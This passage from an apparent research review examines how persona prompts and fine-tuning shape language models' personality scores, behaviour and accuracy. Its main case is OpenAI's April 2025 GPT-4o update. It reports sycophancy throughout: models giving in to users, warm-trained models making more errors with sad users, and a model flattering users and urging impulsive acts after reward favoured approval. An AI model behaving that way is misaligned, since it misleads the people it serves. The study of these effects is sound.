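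Safety training doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Rajput and colleagues repeated the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three models, from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse requests. These did no better overall, although a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B reached three matches. The untuned version of that model had one match in one half of the results and three in the other, so a difference of two matches means little.

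### Steadier answers or deafer models?

One apparent success of the same experiment was that training reduced the variance of the questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%. For GPT-3.5, for example, the variance under one prompt format fell from 1.80 to 1.23 after training on the essays. Rajput and colleagues conclude that training makes models more reliable to test.

The conclusion depends on what the variance was calculated over. Rajput and colleagues say they calculated it over the 32 profiles, and they list it separately for each of three prompt formats. But answers should differ between profiles, since half of them call for an extravert and half for an introvert. A model that answers "is talkative" with 5 for every extravert and 1 for every introvert follows its instructions exactly and has a variance of 4 on that item. A model that ignores the profile and always answers 3 has a variance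 of 0. On this reading, a drop in variance could mean that training made the models less responsive to their instructions.

Lower variance could also mean less noise. A model that picks its answers from 1 to 5 at random has a variance of 2, and the untuned models' variances of 1.52 to 1.91 weren't far below that. A single variance can't separate random variation from variation that follows the profile.

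Some of the trained models may have largely stopped responding to the profile. A model that gives the same answers whatever it is told will match exactly one of the 32 profiles, the one its answers happen to fit. Nine of the 13 trained versions in the table matched exactly one, whereas a model guessing at random would do so only 37% of the time. This isn't proof, because the results aren't independent of each other.

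The published variances differ less across the three formats after training in three of the four models listed. For Llama 3.2 3B, they ranged from 1.65 to 1.88 before training and from 1.40 to 1.44 after it. But two formats can have equal variances and still produce different answers, so showing that rewording matters less after training would require comparing a model's answers for the same profile across the formats.

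### Why did so few profiles match?

Rajput and colleagues blame the essays, because students who write down whatever comes to mind may reveal little about some of their traits, and what they do reveal can mislead. One student described having a blast on a night out and wanting more fun. A trained GPT-3.5 labelled the writer an extravert, but the student had scored as an introvert on the questionnaire. The model also labelled a student who called calculus class boring as low in conscientiousness, although the true label was high. It labelled the other four traits correctly in both cases. Rajput and colleagues would prefer text from situations chosen to bring out particular traits, or an interview by a chatbot that asks more questions when its assessment is uncertain.

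They also argue that scoring one trait at a time, as is usual, hides this kind of failure. If a model gets each trait right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). That is about five profiles out of 32, which is still more than any model achieved.

The gap between accuracy on single traits and accuracy on whole profiles can be even wider if a model's traits move together. If a model could play only two characters, one with every desirable trait and one with every undesirable trait, and always picked the one closer to the request, it would get 69% of the single traits right but match only two of the 32 profiles. Real models may have a similar limitation, since their traits tend to be more strongly correlated than people's. If so, the unrealistic correlations and the failed profiles partly have the same cause.

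Part of the problem must lie in the models or the test rather than in the essays. The untuned models had never been trained on the essays for this task, yet they did just as badly with only a persona prompt.

Most of the models were small, and the largest, GPT-3.5, is old. Small models struggle with combined profiles, and a current model might match many of the 32 profiles from the prompt alone. But size isn't decisive, since FATE-5 recovered profiles fairly accurately with models of 8 to 13 billion parameters trained on questionnaire answers.

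That points to a mismatch between training and testing. Rajput and colleagues trained their models to write essays but tested them on questionnaire items. In a second version, they added half the questionnaire to the training prompts, with invented answers that fitted each student's profile, but still trained the models only to write the essays. SFT then matched eight profiles in total instead of seven.

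The high-or-low labels are crude as well, and with 32 profiles, there are only about 52 training essays for each.

The training may also have been too weak to change much. Training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the adjustments to the model are very small at first and gradually grow. The main text gives a warm-up of 10%, but the settings in the released code give 500 steps, and SFT on the essays takes only about 620. If the runs used the code's settings, the open models trained at full strength for only about a fifth of the run. The warm-up can't be the whole explanation, because the DPO runs were more than three times as long and did no better.

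Finally, the answer scale may have confused some models. For the results in the table, 1 meant "very much like me" and 5 meant "not like me at all", the reverse of the usual order. A model that treated 5 as strong agreement would have been scored as the opposite of the character it was playing. Also, no one read the essays that the trained models wrote, so the essays may have suited the models' profiles better than the questionnaires suggest. Rajput and colleagues list this as a limitation and cite the cost of expert raters.

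Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, did look at written text. They split the same students' essays in half and had two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, write 24 more sentences in the same style. In one condition, the prompt also listed the student's traits. A classifier then estimated the Big Five traits from the resulting text.

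Given half of a student's essay to continue, neither Llama nor DeepSeek matched the student's personality, even when the prompt included all the student's traits. All the continuations scored very low on openness, well below the students' own writing. Llama's also scored as more extraverted and less agreeable. DeepSeek's estimated personality changed sharply between the text it wrote before its reasoning and the text it wrote afterwards, and the change was larger when the prompt included the traits.

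Style may explain part of the drop in openness. The students' essays jump from thought to thought, while Llama's continuations were more predictable, with a perplexity of about 1.9 compared with 2.7 for the students. A classifier might score tidy prose as conventional regardless of the character being portrayed. Classifiers also have a poor record on these essays, and the one Li and colleagues used barely beat guessing. The estimates for individual students are therefore less reliable than the shift they all share.

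## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model does?

A trait score matters to someone who uses a model only if the model behaves accordingly. Suppose a bank uses a persona prompt to tell its assistant that it is careful and disciplined, and the assistant then scores 4.8 out of 5 for conscientiousness. The bank still doesn't know whether the assistant will advise a customer against a reckless investment. If it won't, the score is no use to the bank, even if it is reliable and the whole profile looks human.

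How a model writes is part of its behaviour, and prompts can make it write cheerfully, which is enough for a company that only wants a cheerful chatbot. A model's choices are harder to change. Two studies by largely the same group of researchers, most of them at Caltech, have tested whether a model that calls itself cautious takes fewer risks, and whether one that calls itself agreeable gives in more easily when a user disagrees.

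### Cards, dilemmas and word lists

The first was *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), which began as a workshop paper called *Tracing Human-like Traits in LLMs*. It adapted four tasks that psychologists use with people.

| Behaviour | What the model has to do | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad one costs points and ends the game. | Number of cards |
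| Stereotyping | Assign words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black or White | How one-sided the pairings are |
| Honesty | Answer a factual question and rate its confidence, then rate its confidence in that answer again | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answer again after the user takes the opposite side | How often it switches |

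Twelve instruction-tuned models did these tasks and, in separate conversations, answered the BFI and a questionnaire about self-control. Each model completed all the tasks and questionnaires 27 times, with small changes to the settings. Han and colleagues used research on people to predict how each trait should affect each behaviour. For example, extraverts should turn over more cards, and agreeable people should switch their answers more often.

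About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores may have had some connection with behaviour, since 24% is more than chance would normally produce, but research on people did not help predict its direction. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the six larger models and less in the six smaller ones.

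Larger models did somewhat better. The links went in the same direction as in humans 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B's figure was reliably above chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be narrower in current ones.

### What a persona changed

Han and colleagues then added personas. They tested how a persona that began "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate" affected sycophancy, and how one that described a disciplined and persistent character affected risk-taking.

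Each effect was measured by using a model's scores to predict whether the persona was in its prompt. Depending on the persona's wording, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was there by 37 to 81. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.38, where 1 means no effect. For the disciplined persona, the same rise in self-reported self-control multiplied the odds by 9 to 18, while risk-taking made no significant difference.

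The tasks may have given the personas little chance to affect the models' behaviour. In the card game, the model's instructions are to maximise its points, so a disciplined player and an impulsive one will choose the same number if both do the arithmetic. An agreeable person might also disagree kindly, but a model that may only answer yes or no can't do that. Pooling the models could also hide an effect if the persona made some of them more sycophantic and others less.

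Personas have also changed choices in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything, so a purely self-interested responder accepts any offer above zero. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) reports that personas made up of 6 or 21 traits moved models playing the responder towards the human concern for fairness. The results for proposers were mixed, and a long list of traits could lead a model to reject too many offers. Still, this is evidence that a persona can change more than what a model says about itself.

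### Eleven models and a narrower questionnaire

In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether the Big Five were the wrong instrument for predicting behaviour. Broad traits describe a person across many situations, which makes them poor predictors of any single act. The researchers compared the BFI with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory from social psychology, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitudes, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have.

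The items in such a questionnaire refer directly to the behaviour being studied. For the card game, an item might be about whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully, whereas the BFI has no items about cards. Each version covered one of two approaches to a task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains.

The study tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four kinds of behaviour. For each model, Kocielnik and colleagues calculated the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour across repeated runs, then averaged the correlations over the models. A positive number in the table means the score predicted behaviour in the expected direction. For the Big Five, the table shows the result for the better predictor of the two traits tested on each task.

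| Behaviour | Big Five, same conversation | Planned behaviour, same conversation | Planned behaviour, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about what the models did. Of 88 correlations for individual models, three were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

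### How small is a correlation of 0.07?

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure that the other explains. A correlation of 0.07 gives 0.0049, or about half of one per cent.

Suppose the number of cards a model turns over varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and correlates at 0.07 with the model's openness score. For a run that scores one standard deviation above average on openness, the best prediction is 0.07 × 5 = 0.35 more cards than average. The typical error of such predictions is 5 × √(1 − 0.0049) = 4.99 cards, compared with 5 without the questionnaire.

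The next table compares this with two figures for people. The last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen respondents also shows more of the behaviour, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Extra cards predicted | Higher scorer shows more of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (best Big Five result above) | 0.5% | 0.35 | 52% |
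| 0.20 (about the most a broad trait usually reaches in people) | 4% | 1.0 | 56% |
| 0.47 (intention and behaviour in people) | 22% | 2.35 | 66% |

Kocielnik and colleagues take the 0.20 figure from work that includes Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968), and the 0.47 figure from a 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner. By this standard the models' result is less of a failure than it sounds, because a Big Five score also predicts little about what a person will do on one occasion.

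However, the human figures come from comparing different people, while the models' figures come from comparing runs of the same model at different temperatures and with slightly different instructions. That is more like asking whether one person takes more risks on days when they rate themselves as more open. Comparing the 11 models with each other would be closer to the human research. In that comparison, the more neurotic models took fewer risks, as expected, but the more open ones showed more stereotyping, whereas more open people show less. The other six links the researchers tested weren't significant, and 11 models are too few to support firm conclusions.

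### Scores that don't repeat

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that unreliable measurement can't explain the failure. When they gave the models personas, mean Cronbach's alpha was between 0.79 and 0.86 for the five traits, almost the same as in people. But the correlations of 0.06 and 0.07 come from runs without personas, in which mean alpha was only 0.24 to 0.72. In those runs, openness scores from two conversations with identical settings correlated at 0.01, so the differences in openness were almost pure noise and couldn't predict what the models did.

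The personas were 30 short descriptions of people, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians". With these, the correlation between repeated openness scores rose to 0.61, but for conscientiousness it was still only 0.06, despite an alpha of 0.82. One possible reason is that the models answered all 44 items in a single block, so their answers may have been consistent within each conversation but at a different overall level in the next.

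Scores that are inconsistent when the test is repeated can't predict much about what a model does in another conversation. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure can be expected to be no higher than the square root of its test-retest correlation. That correlation is 0.06 for conscientiousness and 0.61 for openness, so the limits are √0.06 = 0.24 and √0.61 = 0.78.

Openness with personas is therefore a fairer test of the Big Five. Its correlation with risk-taking in the same conversation was 0.21, about as high as such correlations usually get in people. Kocielnik and colleagues describe all their Big Five results with personas as near zero, which doesn't fit this one. But the other seven correlations they list for personas lie between −0.08 and 0.09, so the openness result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. None of the personas described a Big Five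 trait directly. Personas that did might have produced larger and steadier trait differences that behaviour could reflect.

### When the model can still see its answers

The planned-behaviour questionnaire predicted behaviour much better, but partly because it changed that behaviour. If a model fills in a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation, its answers can work like a persona prompt, even if nobody has told it to act consistently.

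In a fresh conversation, the models gave in to the user in 55% of the moral dilemmas. They gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring when uncertain, and 0% after questions about independent judgement. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.9 cards in a fresh conversation, 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses, and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains.

Even answering the BFI had an effect. Afterwards, the models gave in 17% of the time and turned over 13.2 cards. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that questions about the self bring traits and values into the conversation, which then influence what the model does next. This explanation is uncertain, because an unrelated text of the same length might have had a similar effect.

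When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link with sycophancy disappeared. Qwen3 235B had the best record in the earlier study, but its average correlation across the tasks fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average. The link with honesty remained, but it came mostly from three models with correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven others had 0.15 or less.

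Separate conversations are the more realistic test, because an assistant's users don't start by giving it a questionnaire. An auditor who asked a model about independent judgement and then tested it in the same conversation might conclude that it sticks to its own judgement, even though it could give in more than half the time with users.

The negative correlation for stereotyping needs a different explanation, since the models' word pairings hardly changed between conversations. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 6 out of 7 and its intention to sort them by intuition at 3, but always sorts them stereotypically. The higher rating goes with the approach it doesn't follow, so the correlation is negative even though its behaviour never varies. Kocielnik and colleagues think safety training may have changed what models say about bias more than it changed their associations.

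Persona prompts did not produce a clear correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior in any model that lacked one. When the two were measured in separate conversations, the correlation rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty.

### Do trained traits carry over better?

Training might do better than prompting, because a model's weights are the same in every conversation. But no published study seems to give the same behavioural tasks to models with trained Big Five traits and models with prompted ones. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the effects of further training on behaviour much less than those of prompting.

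The indirect evidence is mixed. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. The agreeable persona mostly did not have that effect, though the two studies used different tests. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, but these self-descriptions did not predict behaviour. Training, like a persona prompt, can evidently change a model's questionnaire answers without a matching change in behaviour.

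Training can also change what a model writes while barely changing its questionnaire answers. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train emotions into Llama 3.1 70B. With stronger training, the share of texts that showed the intended emotion rose from 40.9% to 56.2%, but accuracy on self-report questions rose only from 20% to 22%. Fluency fell from 4.7 to 2.7 out of 5. Emotions aren't personality traits, but the result suggests that a questionnaire can miss a change made by training. In the same study's personality experiments, prompting did best on the questionnaire, so studies that rank methods by questionnaire scores may underrate training.

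To settle this question, researchers would have to test both models trained on human data and models given persona prompts on several behavioural tasks, in fresh conversations. They would also have to leave the trait's name out of the trained models' prompts.

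## How does changing a trait affect reasoning and accuracy?

Changing a model's personality might also change how often it answers correctly. In people, some traits correlate with better or worse scores on reasoning tests, so a model that closely imitated people might show the same differences. Li and colleagues tested this by running their BIG5-CHAT models on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The table shows Llama 3 70B's scores out of 100, averaged over the five traits. The prompting results use the one-line prompt.

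| Area | No persona | Prompt, high / low | SFT, high / low | DPO, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 46.6 | 41.7 / 42.1 | 50.0 / 48.9 | 42.8 / 42.0 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 50.8 / 46.9 | 63.6 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 60.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 58.6 | 52.6 / 51.9 | 54.4 / 53.7 | 53.6 / 54.9 |
| Common sense | 53.7 | 58.0 / 60.0 | 79.4 / 78.0 | 53.0 / 62.8 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 54.0 | 45.4 / 49.6 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 39.5 / 47.1 |
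| Average | 54.5 | 49.7 / 50.1 | 60.1 / 59.1 | 48.3 / 53.4 |

The persona prompt lowers the model's average score by four or five points. SFT seems to raise it by about five, but nearly all of that gain comes from common sense. Without the common sense row, the average is 54.8 with no persona, and 55.3 and 54.4 after SFT, so training made little difference on the other tasks.

The common-sense score rose from 53.7 without a persona to 69.8 with a prompt that set openness high and 69.9 with one that set it low. Neither prompt contains any information about the questions, so the model without a persona was probably losing points for a reason other than poor common sense, such as giving its answers in the wrong form. Training on everyday social scenarios may also have helped a little.

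SFT still beats the prompt in every row, usually by a wide margin. This is a better result for training than any of the questionnaire scores. SFT, unlike DPO, lets a developer give a model a trait label without the loss of accuracy that the label causes in an untrained model.

### Anxiety and arithmetic

The largest differences are in mathematics at high neuroticism. The model scored 59.8 with no persona and 29.1 when the prompt called it a highly neurotic person. At the same high level of neuroticism, it scored 59.4 after SFT and 22.1 after DPO.

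The same weights scored 61.8 when the prompt asked for low neuroticism, so the prompted model hadn't lost its ability to do mathematics. It may have been playing someone who panics when faced with a problem. It may also have written so much about being worried that the marking program couldn't find an answer and counted the response as wrong.

DPO probably made this worse by strengthening the differences between anxious and calm replies. SFT only taught the model to reproduce short conversational replies. The model may have learned that the label affects how it chats and has little to do with solving equations.

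Prompts for traits other than neuroticism also hurt performance. Low conscientiousness lowered the mathematics score to 32.1, which fits the idea of a careless person, and low extraversion lowered it to 33.4. The second result is odd, since few people think of introverts as bad at mathematics.

### Do the models resemble people?

Li and colleagues say their results mirror human psychology. According to the research they cite, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness are associated with better reasoning, and extraversion and neuroticism with worse reasoning. The next table shows, for each trait, the average score at the high level minus the average score at the low level.

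| Trait | Expected sign | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | + | +0.3 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | + | +6.0 | +4.0 | +10.9 |
| Extraversion | − | +1.2 | −1.1 | −12.7 |
| Agreeableness | + | +3.1 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Neuroticism | − | −12.7 | −2.5 | −20.6 |

Twelve of the 15 differences have the expected sign, including all five for SFT, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. However, only conscientiousness and neuroticism show the expected sign with all three methods.

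The results also have possible explanations other than a resemblance to people. After SFT, the model scored above its original 54.5 at both ends of every trait. Even the version set to low conscientiousness scored 56.9, whereas we wouldn't expect people to do better on a test after becoming careless. Training itself, or the way it changed the format of the answers, evidently had a larger effect than most of the traits.

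The differences that remain could come from stereotypes. In the text that models learn from, careless people make mistakes and anxious people can't concentrate. A model that plays such a character will make mistakes too, even if nothing in it works like human anxiety.

The human pattern is also vague enough to fit many results. In their summary of the research, Li and colleagues say that agreeableness helps little with analytical tasks and had minimal effect on their models' mathematics. But after SFT, the agreeable model scored 6.3 points higher than the disagreeable one in mathematics, a larger gap than in any other area.

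Extraversion is a clearer case. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared models with people, but they expected extraverts to do better where Li and colleagues expected them to do worse. Both teams report a good match with psychology. Chen and colleagues' results went in the direction they expected in 14 of 19 comparisons.

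The method steered models by strengthening or weakening individual neurons associated with a trait. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings (five traits, each high or low) lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points. All ten settings also raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, by 11 to 15 points. Since high and low settings of the same trait moved each score in the same direction, most of the effect must come from the steering and not from the trait. The effects on reasoning were much smaller in a 14-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family, so they may matter little in current assistants.

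*PTCBENCH* (2026) changed traits by describing life events to GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy commonly fell in the contexts that raised neuroticism most, which agrees with Li and colleagues. But stressful events such as divorce and unemployment tended to improve the model's reasoning. If anxiety harmed reasoning, stressful events should have harmed it most.

### Traits from further reading

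In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) let traits arise as a by-product of training. They further trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on unlabelled text, much of it ordinary human writing such as court opinions, company emails and classic novels. Different mixtures of text produced 11 versions, with names like Legal Analyst and Literary Classicist. They gave each version a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

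Wang and colleagues report that the most successful models were either very expressive or very subdued. They also report that models with weaker social traits reasoned better on complex problems, which they call the "Suppression Advantage". Their main example is the Technical Communicator, which was trained on code and technical questions and answers and scored low on extraversion (2.91) and agreeableness (2.88).

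Their own scores give this claim little support. The Technical Communicator averaged 37.2% over seven groups of subjects in MMLU-Pro. The Literary Classicist averaged 37.3%, although its extraversion score of 3.16 tied for the highest of the 11. The Health Advisor had the same extraversion score and the lowest average, 31.5%.

Wang and colleagues also found that extraversion correlated positively with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, at 0.43 for science and technical subjects and 0.48 for social science. They suggest that extraverted models write more and so work through a problem in more steps. This is evidence against an advantage for suppressed traits, but it is also weak, because the correlations depend heavily on the original Llama. That model had the highest extraversion score (3.33) and beat all 11 versions in 11 of 14 subject scores. Without it, the two correlations fall to about −0.06 and 0.11.

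Further training usually made the model slightly worse, whatever its personality. The Health Advisor's MMLU score on health questions fell from 69.8% to 62.1%, even though it was trained on medical texts.

The trait scores may also be mostly noise. Random answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. If the questionnaire has about 200 items per trait, random answers would usually average between 2.8 and 3.2. The extraversion scores of all 11 versions are in that range. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model, and other work has found that base models answer questionnaires unreliably.

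### Warmer replies, more mistakes

Companies are more likely to want a warm assistant than a neurotic one, but warmth may have a drawback too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), at the Oxford Internet Institute, first described it in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

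The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, containing 3,667 replies. They sampled equally from factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language, so the data were not human-grounded. GPT-4o was told to keep the meaning and the facts the same.

They used SFT to train five models on these replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by calculating whether a text is more likely to follow phrases like "My friend said" than phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

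The original and warm models then answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

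The researchers also added sentences to the questions, saying, for example, that the user was feeling down or believed the Earth was flat. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Message | Extra errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| User expresses some emotion | 8.9 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User shows admiration or deference | 5.2 |
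| User states a false belief | 11.0 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, but sadness widened it by 60%. This is worrying because sad people may be the most likely to seek out a warm assistant.

These averages are smaller than the figures most readers will have seen. The study's abstract gives a rise in error rate of 10 to 30 percentage points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say in their announcement that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". The higher figures presumably come from the worst combinations of model, task and message. Still, a rise of 7.4 points is large for a model that was previously wrong only 10% or 20% of the time.

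### Was it the warmth?

Training on almost anything can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

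In the most important check, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style, then trained cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. (The preprint included only the first two.) The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. Since the warm and cold models were trained on versions of the same conversations, training on those conversations alone can't explain why the warm models did so much worse.

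But warm and cold replies differ in more than warmth. A direct, concise style may itself help a model answer factual questions, and a warm rewrite may soften a correction even when GPT-4o is told to preserve it. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals to check this.

They also gave the same three models the warmth instructions in a prompt, without training them. Accuracy fell again, but by less and not as consistently. When users stated false beliefs, the drop reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. So prompting looks safer than training here, although a fair comparison would need equally warm prompted and trained models.

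Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from people, who often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. If so, human-grounded data could cause the problem as easily as synthetic data. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

### The rebuttal

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published a rebuttal, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added the control that the Oxford study lacked by also training models on the original replies, without rewriting them. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about eight billion parameters each. The table shows how scores changed from the untrained model, in percentage points, with the original replies first and the warm rewrites second.

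| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

On average, the models lost 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, varied conversations and short factual questions.

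This is a serious objection to the Oxford study's results for small models. It is weaker for large models, which Shi and colleagues didn't test. Their dataset was also about ten times as large, which gives a model more opportunity to drift. Their explanation doesn't account for the cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, which kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm versions. The original replies may also have been poor training material, since they came from early versions of ChatGPT. Settling this would require training large models on original, warm and cold replies to the same messages.

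The rebuttal provides even less evidence about sycophancy. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, Llama avoided agreeing with the user only 3.7% of the time before warmth training, so the training could hardly have made it more sycophantic.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests that warmth does have a drawback. The researchers built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples with questions similar to those in the tests. In one version, all the replies were warm. In the other, the tone depended on the situation: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With the warm version, scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA barely changed.

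The results were different for honesty, which Shi and colleagues measured with MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when not under pressure. The table shows the scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Untrained | Warm throughout | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

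Both versions were trained on the same questions, so the gap between them comes from the replies. The test has only 125 items, but the gap is in the same direction in all three models.

Prompting a model to vary its tone also worked. The Oxford study's warmth instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. Of the eight prompts that Shi and colleagues tried, the one that asked for warmth with emotional messages and directness with factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score. It lowered the model's mathematics score by about one point.

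Llama 3.1 8B responded differently to the Oxford instructions. Its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason in steps, but its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. A developer who tested the prompt only on mathematics could have wrongly concluded that warmth improves the model's reasoning in general.

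## What are the risks of shaping the personality of a deployed assistant?

A personality flaw in a deployed assistant can affect far more people than one in an experimental model, which only a few people test. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality and accidentally made it flatter its users, who numbered about 500 million a week. This is the best-documented case of its kind because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

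### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes an update that was meant to make the default personality of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, feel more intuitive. The updated model praised people too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, is safe and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

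An invented example shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose there are only two, one for quality and one for users' approval, and

reward = quality + w × approval.

In this example, a reply's reward is its quality score plus w times its approval score. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank reply gets a reward of 1.00 and the flattering one gets 0.78. If w is 1, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, 1.5 compared with 1.4, and training makes flattery more likely.

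OpenAI believes that something similar happened. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the update as a whole weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked good separately.

Before the release, automatic tests of the model's behaviour had mostly gone well. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and the people who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update.

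The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was the fastest way to address a problem caused by training, but OpenAI didn't rely on it as a complete fix.

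The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model whose personality is faulty, even if the faults are hard to measure. It also promised users a choice of default personalities. This helps people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy it may choose a more flattering personality.

Prompts can also cause sycophancy, but the evidence is stronger for training. In the Oxford study of warm models, for example, prompting models to be warm reduced their accuracy less than training them to be warm did.

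### Is the flattery gone?

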